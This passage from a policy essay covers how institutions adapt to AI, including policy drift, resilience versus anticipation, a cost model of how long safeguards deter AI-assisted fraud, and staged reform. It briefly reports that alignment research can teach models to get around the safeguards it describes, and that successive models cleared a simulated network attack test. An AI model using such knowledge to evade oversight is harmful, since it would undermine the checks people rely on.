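Drift also creates winners, who have a reason to keep the rule as it is. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) points out that blocking an update is easier than passing one and attracts less attention. The losers then build workarounds, which tend to cause new problems because the old rule is still in force. A school that keeps grading home essays and adds an AI detector is using this kind of workaround.

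One study followed four American cases of policy drift over decades. Drift ended in a major new law in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. The study chose cases in which drift had already lasted a long time, so the even split doesn't show how often governments repair drift.

One remedy is to make a rule update itself. With 3% inflation, a fixed minimum wage loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, but a wage linked to prices keeps its value without another vote. A bank regulator could lower the limit on phone transfers whenever voice-clone detectors miss more than an agreed share of fakes in an annual test. A self-updating rule needs a measure that the industry can't easily manipulate, and many functions, such as a fair trial, don't have one.

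Small changes can also rebuild an institution over time. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, describes how German vocational training began with an 1897 law through which an authoritarian government sought to support independent craftsmen as a counterweight to the labour movement. By the late twentieth century, the same system was central to cooperation between unions and employers. The most important revisions didn't coincide with the wars and regime changes in between.

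This suggests that redesign is possible without a crisis. Streeck and Thelen (2005) complain in the introduction to *Beyond Continuity* that scholars tend to dismiss such gradual changes as minor adjustments. But gradual change is slow and can lose an institution's original function. The German system took most of a century to change, and it ended up serving different people from those its founders had in mind.

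### Preparing for one danger or for many

An institution that expects trouble can prepare for a particular danger or improve its ability to deal with whatever happens. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called these strategies *anticipation* and *resilience*. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that it is usually better off learning and recovering from errors. Lodge (2009) applies the distinction to natural hazards, where anticipation covers decisions about how much defence to build and resilience covers dealing with the disaster and its aftermath.

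Part of the case for resilience is that many serious risks come as surprises. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from an American free-market group, adds that greater wealth helps people ride out disasters of any kind.

Suppose a city expects one of ten possible disasters, each of which would cause 100 units of damage. It can afford either a defence that completely prevents one of them or an emergency team that reduces the damage from any of them by 30%. If all ten are equally likely, the defence prevents 10 units of damage on average and the team prevents 30. The defence is better only if the city can identify a disaster that has more than a 30% chance of happening.

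Anticipation suits dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent, such as tampering with voting software and, now, voice cloning. The effect of millions of private political conversations is much harder to predict, which is a reason to fund researchers who can measure it and officials who can respond.

Institutions also have to survive their errors to learn from them. A bank can learn from a hundred small frauds, but a country can't learn much once its government has permanently stopped answering to its citizens. The example's conclusion would change if one of the ten disasters made recovery impossible, because a 30% smaller loss would then help little.

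### How long a safeguard lasts

Hardening can also be the right choice for a limited time, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how long. Let *C* be what it costs a criminal to get past a safeguard, and *V* what the criminal gains by doing so. The safeguard deters a criminal who cares only about profit as long as *C* is larger than *V*. If AI divides the cost by *g* every year, then

*years until an attack pays = ln(C ÷ V) ÷ ln(g)*

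where ln is the natural logarithm. For a safeguard that costs 100 times as much to defeat as the criminal would gain, the results are:

| Yearly fall in the cost of attack | Years the safeguard lasts | Extra years if it is ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 13-fold | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Making a safeguard ten times stronger extends its life by the same number of years, however strong it already is. If a university needs three years to redesign its degrees and the cost of cheating falls 13-fold a year, its present safeguard would have to be about 22 times stronger to last that long. If the cost only halved each year, the present safeguard would last long enough without improvement.

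The figure of 13 comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimates how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score fell on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On one science test, the cost per question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A safeguard against a new AI capability may therefore weaken fastest at the start.

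Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and other work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that tests may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on tests but are more likely to fail elsewhere.

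A factor of 13 is probably too high for a whole attack, even if it is right for the AI. A fraudster also has to buy stolen account details, find people to receive the money and risk prison. Suppose an attack costs £1,000, of which £900 is for AI and £100 for everything else. If the AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, the attack costs £169 after one year and £105 after two. It never costs less than £100, so it is never worthwhile for a criminal who expects to gain £90.

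Safeguards therefore last when they require attackers to do things that AI doesn't make much easier. A thief needs the customer's phone to defeat a device key, and an attacker needs helpers in many buildings to change a paper count. Detectors lack this protection because AI can do most of the work of evading them.

The model can also be too optimistic. It leaves out attackers who don't care about profit, such as a government that wants to disrupt an election. It also assumes that costs fall smoothly, but an attack that no AI could carry out at any price may suddenly become possible. One OpenAI model failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, while its successors succeeded every time.

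Defenders can use AI too. If the same budget buys a safeguard that is *d* times stronger each year, and the gain from an attack grows by a factor of *v*, then

*years until an attack pays = ln(C ÷ V) ÷ ln(g × v ÷ d)*

With *g* at 13, *d* at 5 and a constant gain, the safeguard lasts 4.8 years instead of 1.8. But protection against fraud can have a levee effect, where people respond to the safeguard by putting more money behind it. If this makes the gain grow by half each year, the safeguard lasts only 3.4 years. If *d* is at least as large as *g* × *v*, the attack never becomes profitable and hardening can continue indefinitely.

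*d* is hard to estimate because it depends on how fast staff can install and check what AI produces, as well as on the price of the AI. Some defences hardly improve. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults correctly identified images from early versions of the AI image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

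The formula also gives the same date to every institution with the same safeguard and the same amount at stake, so they may all fail together. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a physical model of a bundle of fibres under a growing load. If the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle at once, whereas damage builds up gradually if their strengths vary widely. By analogy, if banks use different safeguards, the failure of the weakest can warn the others.

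### Keeping options open

Nobody knows what *g* and *d* will be over the next five years, so some researchers prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of values. Winter and Bullock (2026) take this approach to laws on AI itself in *Radical Optionality*, proposing that governments avoid strict rules for now while quickly building the ability to write and enforce good ones. (Charlie Bullock is not the Bullock who wrote about AGI and free societies.)

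Developers would report on their most advanced models, the law would protect employees who raised the alarm, and public bodies would test models. Governments would set security standards to stop thieves from copying models, and could keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. Some rules could take effect only if a stated event occurs.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the US Congress regulated home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. A 2024 California bill would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for a leading system. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another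 bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

They think it would be a mistake to delay building capacity, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They would spend almost without limit, reasoning that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost when the stakes are so high. But that reasoning would justify nearly any measure, since nearly any measure has some chance of helping. Governments also have a limited number of skilled staff, and those who work on one measure can't work on another.

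In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney extends the argument from regulators to institutions in general, including legislatures, the media and AI companies. Watney, who leads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wants institutions that can learn quickly, act on what they learn and avoid mistakes they can't fix.

Expert advice on AI can change completely in a few years. According to Watney, AI safety researchers used to agree that models should learn from alignment research so they would understand what people wanted. Many now think models should not learn from it, because it can teach them to get around the safeguards it describes. A law that required people to follow the old advice would now be doing harm.

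Watney doubts that there will be a decade for trial and error, and suggests having two or three organisations try different approaches to the same task. He also wants people to draft policies before a crisis, because legislators may otherwise panic or adopt rules that industry has written. Both proposals are sensible, but he supports them only with historical comparisons, not tests.

Greater capacity is dangerous if governments misuse it. Winter and Bullock accept that governments could use new powers to entrench themselves or punish opponents, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

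Neither essay deals fully with the lock-in that grows during a delay. If Hacker is right about drift, a government that delays may lose the political support it needs to restructure, even if it keeps the legal power.

### Redesign under time pressure

If safeguards last only a few years, institutions may have to redesign themselves faster than they can think the changes through. Haste makes errors more likely. It also makes it easier for an industry or agency to shape new rules to serve itself, which is called *capture*, because few outsiders have time to read them. The employers who benefited from the 1974 clause kept it for decades. A rushed AI law could contain many such clauses, so a flawed institution that people understand may be safer than its replacement.

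This is a serious argument against rebuilding many institutions at once. Trials, expiry dates and running the old and new versions side by side can reduce the danger of changing a single procedure, though the evidence for each is mixed.

A trial introduces the change in some places first and compares them with others, as Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand did with fingerprint checks. But a trial can mislead if different people run the final version. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues found that extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme but not when the government did.

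Institutions also ignore results. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to their letters and other messages. The cities adopted the changes after only 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence had little effect on whether they did. A trial is more likely to change what a city does if officials agree beforehand how they will act on each possible result.

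*Parallel running* means keeping the old procedure in use until the new one has been shown to work. Canada's government did not do this in 2016, when it moved about 290,000 civil servants to a new pay system called Phoenix. It had cancelled a planned pilot and cut hundreds of pay specialists' jobs. Tens of thousands of people were then paid too much, too little or nothing, and the government had no working system to return to. The auditor general called the project an "incomprehensible failure". Famous disasters like this show what can go wrong without parallel running, but not how much it helps on average.

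Keeping an old route open alongside a new one works better against mistakes than against attackers, who can choose the weaker route. If a bank introduces device keys but keeps its voice check for everyone, fraudsters will target the voice check. The bank could keep the voice check for small payments only.

An *expiry date* ends a rule automatically unless legislators renew it. People who want to block change lose the advantage that drift gives them, because the rule's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a good test. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

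One of the others was the power used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. It lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored it only in a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced Congress to decide, but Edward Snowden had revealed the programme two years earlier, and without his leaks Congress might well have renewed the power unchanged. An expiry date seems to work best when legislators have new information by the time it arrives.

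Useful rules can expire too. An American law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over the federal budget. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only temporarily. Expiry dates are therefore safest for new rules that people could manage without for a while. That includes a temporary permission for an agency to search bank records, but not a right to appeal to a human.
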